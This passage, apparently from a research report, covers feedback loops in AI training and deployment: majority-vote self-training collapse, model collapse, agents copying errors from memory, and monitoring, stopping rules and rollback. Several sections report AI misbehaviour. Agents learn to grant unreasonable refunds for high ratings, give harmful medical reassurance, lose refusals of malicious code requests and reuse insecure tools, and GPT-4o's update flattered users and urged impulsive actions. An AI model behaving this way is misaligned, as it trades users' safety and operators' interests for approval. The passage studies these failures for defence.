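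Researchers disagree about whether fresh questions help or harm a model trained this way. Shafayat and colleagues also trained their model on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME and saw no collapse in accuracy. They suggest that the votes soon became unanimous, which left nothing to reward, and that a constant supply of fresh questions drives a model towards a single answer for everything. Wilson and colleagues see repetition as the danger and recommend fresh and varied questions. Both could be right about different failures. Repeating a few questions makes the model settle on the answers it started with, which helps a strong model and harms a weak one, while a long run on new questions gives it time to find a shortcut that works on all of them. Neither group varied repetition while holding everything else constant.

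### Tool checks

The most direct remedy is to use evidence from outside the model. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), a second language model turns the worked steps in each response into a short Python program, runs it and checks whether the result matches the response's final answer. Responses that pass get extra votes, five in the best-performing version.

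Suppose six of ten responses say 12 and four say 15, and 15 is right. An ordinary vote picks 12. Now suppose each response that passes the check counts as five votes and each of the others counts as one. If one of the six passes and three of the four do, 12 gets 5 + 5 = 10 votes and 15 gets 15 + 1 = 16, so 15 wins.

This method beat ordinary majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of model and test, though some of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. The largest relative gain was on the 2024 AIME, where one model scored 20.8% instead of 15.8%. The checks also saved computation. With 16 responses per question, the model scored 20.0% using 60% fewer tokens than the ordinary method used with 64 responses.

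The clearest result comes from logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Before training, the model solved 52.1% of them. Majority-vote training lowered this to 48.6%, while training with checks from a logic solver raised it to 78.5%.

The checks were often wrong. In one set-up the verifier judged only 73% of responses correctly, which is why Liao and colleagues give passing responses more votes instead of discarding the rest. A very weak verifier made the pseudo-labels less stable than an ordinary vote did. The program follows the response's own working, so it can catch an arithmetic mistake more easily than a misreading of the question. If every response misreads the question in the same way, every program may confirm the same wrong answer. For tasks such as advice or summarising, there may be no program to run.

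### Labels from a frozen model

Shafayat and colleagues also tried storing all the original model's pseudo-labels before training began. Training stayed stable, and the model performed about as well as it had with continually updated votes. Stored labels break the loop because the model's later answers can't alter them. If a model is right 45% of the time on many two-answer questions, 42.5% of its stored majority-of-three labels are right, and that share stays the same in later rounds. This keeps the labels from getting worse, but it also means that a model that starts at 55% doesn't get more accurate labels as it improves.

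At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the current model's responses with votes from the original model. These labels were nearly as accurate as those from the current model's votes (33% correct compared with 35%), but they delivered only 63% of the useful part of the update, while the current labels delivered 98%.

The two findings are compatible because one concerns stability over a whole run and the other concerns the strength of a single update. Losing 37% of an update's useful part is similar to training more slowly, which a developer may well accept to avoid collapse. A developer could also refresh the stored labels occasionally, after checking the newer model against true answers, though neither paper tests this.

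Other changes to training reduce the damage without adding information about which answers are correct. Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the third of the DAPO questions where the original model's answers agreed most, and saw no collapse in three passes through them. Wang and colleagues made smaller updates when a vote was close. With their method, accuracy on the MMLU-Pro questions rose to 45.3% instead of falling to 10.9%, but training on AIME25 still collapsed, as it did with the other methods. Their method addresses errors that come from sampling too few answers. They acknowledge that when the majority answer would still be wrong with many more samples, the error generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

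### Buying a few true answers

Where no tool can check the answers, a developer can pay experts to label some of the questions. Even a few labels help the developer decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and accuracy on these peaked at nearly the same step as on the other tests. With so few problems, the measured accuracy has a margin of error of up to about 7 percentage points, so a developer can detect a collapse but not a small decline.

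Choosing which pseudo-labels to correct is harder. Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions several times each. On 700 questions its answers mostly agree, and 5% of the pseudo-labels are wrong. On the other 300 its answers are closely split, and half of the pseudo-labels are wrong. A hundred true answers would correct about 50 pseudo-labels if the developer used them on the closely split questions, but only about five if used on the others.

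But the confident errors are more likely to go unnoticed, and they do more damage if they share a cause, such as a common misconception. The developer would have to check 60 randomly chosen confident answers to have a 95% chance of finding an error. A sensible plan therefore includes both close votes and confident answers, and records each question's chance of selection. If the developer finds 50 errors in 100 close votes and 3 in 60 confident answers, the raw error rate is 33%. Weighting by selection probability, as in the section on correcting records, gives the correct rate of 18.5%.

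Wilson's results suggest that developers could also use these labels to find wrong answers and see what they have in common. This may help more than correcting the answers if errors are specific to individual questions, because correcting a hundred of them will then barely change the direction of training.

Rahman and colleagues used their outside information before the reward-based training began, by teaching a Llama model to imitate 43,500 worked solutions that ended in correct answers. The model then improved with majority-vote training, which had failed before. Teaching it final solutions to the same questions without the reasoning did not produce this effect. The gains were largest when the model had also been trained on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, so this remedy suits a developer with the resources to improve the model first.

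### Replacing the original text or adding to it

Developers also train new models to imitate text that earlier models wrote, without any vote or reward. If developers repeat this over several generations, the text can lose variety and accuracy, which researchers call model collapse. How much the text degrades depends largely on whether developers replace the original data with generated text or add the generated text to it.

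Suppose one of 1,000 human-written documents mentions a rare fact. A model learns from these documents and generates 1,000 new ones, each with a 0.1% chance of mentioning the fact. There is a 37% chance that none does. If each later model learns only from the previous model's documents, a lost fact cannot return, and the chance of losing it within ten generations is about 84%. If the developer keeps the original documents and adds each new batch to them, the fact always remains in the data.

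Common features drift as well. Suppose exactly half of the original documents use British spelling. If each batch replaces the last, the share after 100 generations typically differs from 50% by about 15 percentage points, and it eventually reaches 0% or 100%. If each batch is added to the earlier ones, the typical difference never exceeds about 1.3 points. The share stabilizes in the growing collection for the same reason as in the urn in the section on predictive policing.

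In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern when they trained series of real language models. Each model tended to be worse than the last when generated text replaced the original text, but adding generated text to the original avoided the collapse.

Adding data protects less well against a systematic bias. If each model mentions rare facts 10% less often than its training data do, the rate falls to 35% of its original level after ten generations with replacement. With accumulation, it falls to 81% after ten generations and 66% after 100, because generated text makes up an ever larger part of the collection. A steady supply of new human text, which is the stable signal in Hardt's terms, stops the decline. If each generation's data are 20% new human text and 80% output from the latest model, the rate settles at 71% of its original level.

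These calculations concern models that copy all the text they receive. Majority-vote training rewards some responses and penalises others, so it can improve a model or ruin it much faster than copying would. Shafayat and colleagues consider it an open question how far the findings on model collapse apply to this kind of training.

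## Letting agents reuse their past runs

A language model's past answers can affect its later ones without any retraining if the model reads them again. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools or typing commands and reading the results. Many agents have a memory that holds records of past runs or rules drawn from them. When a new task arrives, the system retrieves the most relevant entries and adds them to the prompt. These entries change the model's behaviour but not its parameters.

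### One mistake, stored and copied

Suppose a hospital's agent answers questions about patient records by writing short database programs. A manager asks how many patients the hospital admitted in March. The agent counts admissions, so a patient admitted twice is counted twice. The program runs without an error, and the system stores the question and the program as a completed task.

A month later, the manager asks the same question about April. The system finds the March run in its memory and puts it in the prompt as an example. The model copies the program, changes the date and repeats the mistake, and the system stores this run too. When the manager asks about May, the prompt contains two examples with the same mistake, although the second was copied from the first. If the system retrieves four examples per task, all four may soon contain the same error.

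Some systems also ask a language model to draw general rules from the stored runs. Here the rule might be "to count patients, count the rows in the admissions table". The agent could then make the same mistake on questions that look different from the original, such as how many people with diabetes the hospital treated.

How far the errors spread depends on how closely the agent follows its memory and on which runs the system stores. Suppose the agent gets 10% of tasks wrong when all its records are right, and each percentage point of wrong records adds 0.8 of a point to its error rate. If the system stores every run, the error rate climbs towards 0.10/(1 − 0.8) = 50%, by the same arithmetic as the loan-price loop. Correct records at the start slow the climb. If there are 100 of them, the error rate is 21% when the memory holds 500 records and 30% when it holds 3,200, so a short trial would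 show only part of the increase.

Checking runs before storing them greatly lowers the error rate, even if the check is imperfect. If it accepts every correct run and rejects half of the wrong ones, the rate settles at 18% instead of 50%. If it rejects 80% of the wrong ones, the rate settles at 12%.

### How closely agents follow their records

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this on three agents. One answered questions about hospital records by writing code, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on internet-connected devices. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. Each agent started with 100 or 180 records in its memory and then did 1,200 to 2,392 tasks.

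When a new task closely resembled a retrieved one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. The correlation alone doesn't prove that the agent copied, because similar tasks often have similar right answers.

A comparison with error-free memory gives stronger evidence. For the driving agent, the researchers retrieved the same examples for each task but replaced the agent's own stored paths with the correct ones. The agent did better with the correct paths, and when the system stored every run, the gap grew over time. Only the stored paths differed between the two versions, so errors in those paths explain the gap. When the system stored only runs that were close to the correct path, the gap narrowed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own paths than with the correct ones.

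The choice of what to store had a large effect on two of the three agents:

| What the system added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Device attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The figures are success rates over the whole sequence of tasks. Storing every run gave the lowest rate for all three agents, though the difference was negligible for device attacks. The last row is a best case because it represents a human reviewer who always knows the right answer. For the hospital agent, the language model's check was only the agent's own signal that it had finished the task, yet it more than doubled the success rate compared with storing every run.

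Bad examples can also lower an agent's performance without a feedback loop. When Xiong and colleagues added random noise to the driving agent's starting records and had it store nothing new, its performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks. An operator who finds an agent performing badly should therefore check the records it started with as well as those it added.

### Mistakes that build up within one run

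An agent can also repeat its own mistakes before anything reaches its memory. At each step, the model reads the record of the run so far, so it may build on a false assumption it made earlier. Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* that an agent's failure at step 15 may be caused by a mistake at step 3.

Two experiments from the first section tested parts of this process. Kumaran and colleagues (2025) showed a model its own answer, and Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly passed one observation back to a model. Neither experiment involved an agent on a long task, so they don't show how large the effect would be in that setting.

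When one mistake makes later mistakes more likely, the effect is larger in longer runs. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 2% of steps while its record is clean, but on 10% of steps once the record contains a mistake. The higher rate raises the average number of mistakes from 0.4 to 0.67 over 20 steps, and from 2 to 6.5 over 100 steps.

The chance of completing 100 steps without any mistake is 13% in both cases, because the higher error rate begins only after the first mistake. A developer who counts only flawless runs therefore can't detect the effect. Comparing the steps before and after the first mistake is better, but it can mislead because difficult tasks produce more mistakes throughout. A cleaner test would be to take correct partial runs, insert a mistake into a random half of them, and compare how the agent continues in each half.

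The environment can interrupt this loop. In an example from Fang and colleagues, an agent tries to check out of an online shop without a payment method, gets an error message, adds a payment method and tries again. The hospital agent gets no error message, because a program that counts the wrong thing still returns a number. Its designers could add a check halfway through, such as comparing the count with the number of distinct patient identifiers. Without a check, the agent may carry the mistake to the end of the run, and the system may then store the run as an example.

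### Why deleting a bad rule may not remove the error

Even if the hospital's engineers delete the bad counting rule, the runs the agent completed under it stay in memory, with their wrong programs. When the system next draws rules from its runs, it may write the same bad rule again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction.

They divide the risk into three probabilities. Let q be the chance that the runs used to write a new rule include one whose prompt contained a faulty rule. Let α be the chance that the new rule is then faulty too, and η the chance that the system stores it. The chance that all three happen is

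q · α · η.

With values of 30%, 40% and 50%, the product is 6% for each new rule. Designers can block this route by reducing any of the three values to zero, for instance by excluding the affected runs or rejecting every faulty rule. The product applies each time a rule is written and doesn't measure whether errors grow from round to round.

Wang and colleagues propose a memory that stores runs and their outcomes but no rules. For each task, the system retrieves similar runs and either shows them to the agent directly or has a language model write advice from them, which it discards after the task. It chooses between these options based on their results on similar tasks, with a bonus for options it has rarely tried, much like the optimistic rule for the clinic. The discarded advice can still influence later tasks because the runs it shaped stay in memory.

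They tested this design on text-based household chores (the ALFWorld benchmark), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld), using three openly available models. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. The table gives success rates after the tenth round.

| Memory | Average of all nine settings | Llama-4-Scout on ScienceWorld | Gemma-4-31B on ScienceWorld |
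|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 9.4% | 44.2% |
| Runs | 53.5% | 20.0% | 51.7% |
| Rules | 49.0% | 18.9% | 46.7% |
| Runs and stored rules | 49.3% | 7.2% | 56.3% |
| Runs and temporary rules | 59.9% | 30.6% | 54.1% |

With Llama, storing both runs and rules gave a worse result than having no memory. With Gemma, the same design scored highest on ScienceWorld, so stored rules aren't always harmful. Its 2.2-point lead over temporary rules may be chance, because the score for temporary rules had a standard deviation of 6.3 points across three repetitions. Temporary rules had the highest success rate in seven of the nine settings, including in comparison with other published methods.

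Llama's 7.2% success rate may be due to stopping too early rather than copying errors. With both runs and rules, it averaged only 1.15 model calls per task, compared with 5.25 with runs alone. An agent that stops after one call will fail most tasks, whatever its memory contains. Wang and colleagues note that the low success and short runs are consistent with early stopping, but they don't establish the cause.

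A narrower comparison isolates the effect of storing advice. Two versions of the agent used newly written advice for the current task, but only one kept it for later tasks. Discarding the advice raised Llama's success rate from 26.7% to 54.7% on household chores and from 34.0% to 46.3% on shopping. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the gains were only 3.3 points on chores and 6.7 points on shopping.

This doesn't prove that errors pass from old rules to new ones, so the researchers also traced which rules came from which. They flagged a rule if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But difficult tasks could make both an old rule and its descendants look bad. The audit also omits group sizes, so we can't judge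 how precise the 55-point figure is.

In another test, an agent received rules that were deliberately right or wrong. On 30 tasks involving everyday apps, it succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with correct rules (about five more tasks) and 20% with wrong ones (about one fewer). Refusing to store any rules may therefore prevent more successes than failures, at least when most of the rules are correct. However, the test measured only the immediate effect, and a wrong rule could do more damage if the agent kept storing the runs it produced using that rule.

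### Successful runs can mislead too

Storing only successful runs removes many errors, but a run that succeeded once may not suit a later task. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, gave agents ten similar successful runs for each of 134 household tasks. Qwen2.5-14B solved 72.4% of the tasks without these runs and only 20.1% with them.

The main problem was that the stored runs used an older wording for some commands, not that the examples were too long. Cutting the examples from about 15,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) to 2,000 raised success to only 23.1%. After the researchers changed 19 of 877 lines to the current wording, the agent solved 82.1% of the tasks. With freshly collected runs, which needed no changes, it solved 79.9%.

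This experiment used a fixed memory, so it did not test a feedback loop. It shows, however, that an entry can become harmful without anyone changing it. An operator who updates a tool or its commands should therefore retest the old records, even if they were all correct when stored.

### From failed tasks to harm

An agent can also complete a task in a way that harms someone. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it misevolution when an agent's attempts to improve itself lead to undesirable or harmful behaviour. They studied several ways this can happen, including through memory.

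In one experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through 50 software problems over three rounds and wrote down strategies from its runs. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the strategies to 54.4% with them, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

The baseline agent had no memory, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the particular strategies from the effect of adding any long text about coding to the prompt. It also compares only the start and the end, so it doesn't show whether safety fell gradually with each round. Adding an instruction to treat the memories as references and decide independently raised refusals to 66.9%. The memories hadn't changed, so part of the decline in safety came from how the agent used them.

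In a second experiment, a customer service agent went through 100 rounds with simulated users, and the researchers tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its safety stayed stable until round 60 and then dropped suddenly. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings.

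The rating was a real outcome within the simulation, so the agent had not simply counted its own decision as evidence. But the rating measured only the customer's satisfaction, not the shop's interests. Shao and colleagues also illustrate how a service agent could learn from such ratings to offer refunds to customers who haven't asked for them. In the 100-round test, as with the clinic's first two patients, a single result had a lasting effect. But the test was only one sequence of rounds, so it can't show how often such a collapse happens or when to expect one.

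The main service tests covered more models but didn't let agents build up their own histories. Shao and colleagues instead wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with an invented history of actions and ratings. In one medical case, the history favoured reassurance, and the agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the harmful pattern in more than 60% of cases, but never did so without the histories. These results show that the models were susceptible to a misleading history, but not how often agents would build one up unaided.

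An agent can also store tools it has written. Shao and colleagues tested agents built on eight models with 25 pairs of similar tasks, where the second task in each pair involved a security risk. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack an archive, then reuse it on an archive designed to place files outside the chosen folder. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In some of these cases the tool was insecure, and in others the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

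Changes to an agent's working procedure can also reduce safety. The researchers let one system revise its own procedure for coding tasks over 20 rounds. The version that scored best wrote three answers to each request, then combined them or chose one. The share of malicious requests it refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Probability may explain most of this drop. If each answer independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the system refused only when all three were refusals, it would refuse 4.8% of the time.

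### Deciding what to store and who checks it

The safest general choice is to store each run, with its outcome and date, separately from the rules drawn from it. The system can then discard or rewrite a rule without losing the evidence behind it. Wang and colleagues' results favour writing new rules for each task, but the Gemma result and the test with correct rules are reasons to try stored rules too before rejecting them.

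The outcome in the record is only as reliable as the check behind it. If no one has confirmed that a run succeeded, Fang and colleagues' system infers success from the agent's own comments during the run. This makes the method usable in many more settings, but an inferred success is a pseudo-label, like the majority votes in the previous section. The hospital agent would report success for its wrong count, because it has no sign that anything went wrong. The record should therefore state who or what judged the outcome, so that the system can give more weight to a confirmed success than to an inferred one.

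Approving each rule separately may not be enough either. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 assess new rules for the shopping tasks before storing them. With Qwen, this raised the success rate from 38.7% to 46.0% when the memory held only rules. But adding the approved rules to the system that wrote temporary advice lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Designers should test the whole memory on new tasks, since rules that look sound individually may still conflict or distract the agent.

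For a service agent, the check also needs to cover the interests of people who don't give ratings. A shop could record whether each refund followed its policy and exclude those that didn't from the agent's examples, even if the customer was pleased. In medicine, the equivalent would be to record whether the patient received appropriate care.

### Deciding when to delete

Xiong and colleagues tested deleting records that had been used several times with poor results. When the system judged results against the correct answers, deletion raised accuracy for all three agents, by 0.9 to 4.3 percentage points. When a language model judged them, accuracy rose by 0.7 points for the hospital agent but fell by 3.0 for driving and 7.6 for device attacks. A poor judge can do more damage when it deletes records than when it only selects new ones, because it also removes good records already in use.

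Some records closely match a new task but don't lead to a similar output, so they can be correct and still be poor examples. The researchers call this problem misaligned experience replay, and many of the deleted records had it.

Deletion also has the same weakness as a greedy rule. Suppose the system deletes a record if fewer than 70% of its first five uses succeed. A record that leads to success 80% of the time has a 26% chance of failing this test, and once deleted, it can't gather new results that would restore it. Archiving records instead of deleting them, and occasionally trying them again, would reduce the loss.

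A record's success rate can also reflect the difficulty of the tasks that retrieve it. To measure the record's effect, an operator can leave it out of a random half of the prompts that would have included it. Distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 60% one would take about 80 tasks in each half. This is practical for a rule that the agent uses every day, but not for most records of a single run.

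Deleting records that the agent rarely retrieves is simpler and saves space. With the strict check, this cut the hospital agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 without reducing accuracy. The device agent's memory shrank from 860 records to 148, and its accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Designers should exempt records of rare emergencies, which may go unused for months but still be valuable when an emergency occurs.

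### Tracing what a bad record has influenced

When engineers find a bad record, they need to know which later runs and rules its error may have affected. The log should therefore list the memory entries in each run's prompt and the runs each rule came from. Fang and colleagues' system links every piece of advice to its source run for this purpose. It also merges overlapping advice, and a merged entry needs links to all of its sources. If engineers delete an entry, they should keep its identifier in the log so they can still trace the runs and rules it influenced.

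In the hospital example, the engineers would start from the March run and find that its program was in April's prompt and that both months' programs were in May's. They would also find the general rule and every run that used it. They could then correct the programs or exclude these runs when the system next writes rules.

A single bad record can have many descendants. Suppose a memory starts with 100 records, one of them bad, and each new run retrieves four records at random and then adds its own. By the time the memory holds 1,000 records, on average well over half of them will descend from the bad one. Real systems retrieve records of similar tasks, so the descendants will usually be concentrated in one area, where they may make up nearly all the records.

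A run that descends from a bad record isn't necessarily wrong, because the agent may have ignored the bad example. Deleting every descendant could therefore destroy much of a useful memory. It is better to set the descendants aside, search them for the specific mistake and put back those that don't contain it. The hospital's engineers could search for programs that count admissions without removing repeated patients. If an error takes too many forms to search for, they may have to restore a copy of the memory from before it appeared, as the next section describes.

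## Monitoring a deployed system and deciding when to stop it

Restoring an earlier copy of an agent's memory, a lending model or a triage tool helps only if someone notices the error and has kept the copy. Before release, operators should plan how they will detect errors and keep earlier copies, because afterwards many of the records they would use to spot a problem come from the system itself.

### Simulating the loop before release

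Testing a model on old data checks its predictions but not what happens when it retrains on the results of those predictions. To test the whole loop, a developer can write a simulation in which the model makes decisions, simulated people respond, and the model retrains on only the outcomes the real system would record. The simulation should run for as many rounds as the real system will. The developer should repeat it from several plausible starting records, including one in which the best option did badly at first.

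In the urn model with equal crime rates, area A gets 60% of the patrols on average if the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones, and 40% if it starts with four red and six black. With only ten crimes on file, either start could easily have arisen by chance, so a department that saw this result would know that early records can have a lasting effect on patrols. The department should also run the model many times from each start. From six red and four black, A's final share has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so departments with identical starting records would end up with very different patrol allocations.

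Simulating only a few groups can miss a trap. The lender with the penalty price trapped 7% of its groups. At that rate, 20 simulated groups have a 23% chance of showing no trap, and 42 are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

A system can reach the same end state from every starting point and still be unsafe. The loan-price loop, for example, always ended with 25% of borrowers in default. The developer should therefore compare the end state with the true rates, which the developer chose for the simulation. The result also depends on how the simulated people respond. Semsar and colleagues assumed that patrols don't prevent crime, and a police department could run the simulation with and without that assumption.

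### Keeping some cases outside the loop

After release, the operator can measure the loop's effect by keeping a randomly chosen set of cases outside it. A fixed procedure decides these cases, and their outcomes don't enter the system's training data. The lender from the loan-price example could give a random 5% of its borrowers a price that ignores predicted risk. Once the loop had settled, 10% of this group would default, compared with 25% of the other borrowers. With about 100 loans in each group, the lender would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. After the first retraining, when the gap is only six points, the lender would need nearly five times as many loans for the same chance, so with a small group it would probably detect the damage late.

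The fixed procedure must not learn from records that the feedback loop produced. The analysts in the Los Angeles policing trial learned from such records, so their maps were not an independent comparison.

Randomly selecting individuals can also miss effects that spread between people. If self-employed people hear that the bank refuses them and stop applying, they disappear from both sets. The bank could randomise whole branches instead, but 20 branches give much less precise results than 20,000 borrowers. It also has to check both sets equally closely for harm. If a hospital sees the patients triaged by its tool more often than its other patients, it will find a larger share of their complications.

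Some people in the outside set may get worse decisions than the system would have given them. The drawbacks of random trials, discussed earlier, limit how large the set should be.

### Warning signs and what they miss

Operators can also watch for four patterns in the system's ordinary records. None of them proves that a loop is harmful, and a harmful loop may not produce all four.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | What it can miss |
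|---|---|---|
| Decisions concentrate on fewer options | The system has found the best option | Harm that grows while the mix of decisions stays the same |
| Confidence or agreement rises but accuracy doesn't | The accuracy sample is too small to show a real gain | Errors the model was confident about from the start |
| Reported performance parts from independent evidence | The two sources cover different people | Predictions that make themselves true |
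| Total harm rises at a constant rate per use | More people use the system | Harm that arrives late or goes unrecorded |

A simple measure of concentration is the effective number of options, 1/Σp², where p is each option's share of the decisions. Four equally common options give 4, while shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% give 1.4. The operator should calculate it separately for different groups. If a clinic ends up giving every younger patient treatment A and every older patient treatment B, the overall figure can stay at 2 even though neither group's records contain any comparison of the two treatments.

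Confidence is easy to track because the system produces it with every answer, but measuring accuracy requires known correct answers. Majority-vote training has driven agreement towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero, as described earlier. Checking 100 answers would expose a collapse that large, but the margin of error can be as much as 10 percentage points, so the operator may miss a slower decline.

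Independent evidence reveals the errors a lender misses when it tests its model only on people it approved, but it doesn't reveal that a prediction caused its own outcome. In the loan-price loop, the prediction causes the defaults, so even an outside recount would match it. Only a comparison with borrowers outside the loop shows that the default rate could have been 10%.

Harm per use can stay flat while the number of people harmed rises sixteenfold, as in the first section's example. The operator should plot both the rate and the total, along with an estimate of the harm the alternative would have caused.

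### How many harmless cases are enough

If an option harms 1% of people, the chance that n independent cases show no harm is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so it takes about 300 cases without harm to rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence. If one case shows harm, the requirement rises to 473 cases.

These figures hold only if every harm is recorded. If only half are, the same conclusion requires 598 cases with no recorded harm. The figures also hold only if one case's outcome is unrelated to another's, which may be false if 30 agent runs copied the same stored example. If cases come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the original requirement grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to roughly 840 cases.

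Frequent retraining makes this test harder to pass, because harmless cases under one version of a model are only indirect evidence about the next. An operator that can check 50 cases a week needs six weeks to check the 300 it requires, so if the system retrains every week, no version will pass. The operator could retrain less often, check more cases, or show that each update changes too few decisions to matter.

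### Stopping rules fixed in advance

A stopping rule specifies what to measure, which cases to count, the threshold for stopping, and who must act. Operators should write it before release, when nobody is yet defending a decision to launch.

A hospital might accept serious harm in 0.2% of cases and decide to stop its system at the third such harm among the first 300 independently checked cases. If the true rate is 0.2%, this rule stops the system by mistake about 2% of the time. It stops the system more than 99% of the time if the true rate is 3%, but only 58% of the time if the rate is 1%. If the hospital considers a 1% rate unacceptable, it can choose to stop after fewer harms, but this would cause more false alarms.

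Checking repeatedly increases the chance of a false alarm. A lender that compares each week's new loans inside and outside the loop, and stops the system if the difference is significant at the usual 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks. Requiring a significance level of 0.25% each week keeps the chance over all 20 weeks to 5% or less, but the lender will take longer to notice real harm. Where the harm is severe and a pause would cause little disruption, it makes sense to tolerate more false alarms.

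Freezing the model or closing its memory to new entries prevents further learning, but the system continues to make the same harmful decisions. Sending cases to staff stops those decisions too, provided enough staff are available. The stopping rule should also say what happens if outcomes from the outside set stop arriving. The operator then no longer knows whether the system is safe and should at least stop updating it.

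### Rolling back more than the model

Restoring an old model does little to undo the damage if the model is then retrained on records collected under its replacement. Suppose the lender that charges a penalty price at a predicted risk of 30% or more notices the feedback loop after making 1,000 penalty-price loans to one group, 500 of which have defaulted. If it restores the original model and later retrains it on all the loan records, it will need more than 1,000 new loans at the normal price, where 10% default, before the group's average default rate falls below 30%. If it retrains sooner, it will charge the group the penalty price again.

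The lender should therefore mark each record with the model version and the price that produced it. It can then leave the penalty-price loans out when it estimates risk at the normal price, but keep them as evidence of what the penalty does. A usable backup contains the model, its training data, its thresholds and any prompts or memories it used, all from the same date. For an agent, engineers may also have to trace which later runs copied a faulty memory, as described in the previous section.

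Restoring the system's files does not undo the effects of its decisions on people. Borrowers who defaulted because of the penalty may now have poor credit bureau scores, and the restored model may refuse them because it uses those scores. The lender can refund the extra interest, correct its reports to the bureau and invite refused applicants to apply again, but it can't reopen a shop that closed for lack of credit. When a mistake could cause harm that can't be fully undone, the operator should release the system to a small share of people first and wait for their outcomes before extending it.

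### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented withdrawal of this kind is that of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that its answers tended to please users at the expense of good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

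OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no measurements of each change's separate effect.

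Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, safety checks, hands-on trials by experts and an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model. The automated test results were generally good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although their trials hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

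The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. It measured users' ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the model, but training had already rewarded the model partly for good ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on such a test whether or not its advice is sound. The expert testers provided evidence that didn't depend on users' approval, but OpenAI had no rule for blocking a release because of their doubts.

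The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Having an earlier version ready kept the exposure short. OpenAI doesn't describe what happened to the ratings and memories that ChatGPT collected during those days.

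OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases and said it would announce even subtle updates. OpenAI committed to these changes in process but did not publish a level of sycophancy that would stop a release.

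The case was only partly a feedback loop across deployments. Users rated ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI trained the next version on such ratings, and users then rated the new version's answers, which makes one round of a loop. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and does not report training a later model on ratings of the sycophantic one, so its account does not show sycophancy growing from round to round. It does describe a step that could cause such growth, since agreeable answers can earn better ratings and training makes well-rated answers more common. OpenAI also found that users' stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

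### Goblins across several model versions

Successive OpenAI models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, an increase that did not seem alarming at the time. After GPT-5.4, investigators found that 66.7% of the mentions came from the 2.5% of responses written in an optional "Nerdy" personality. Those responses had about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest.

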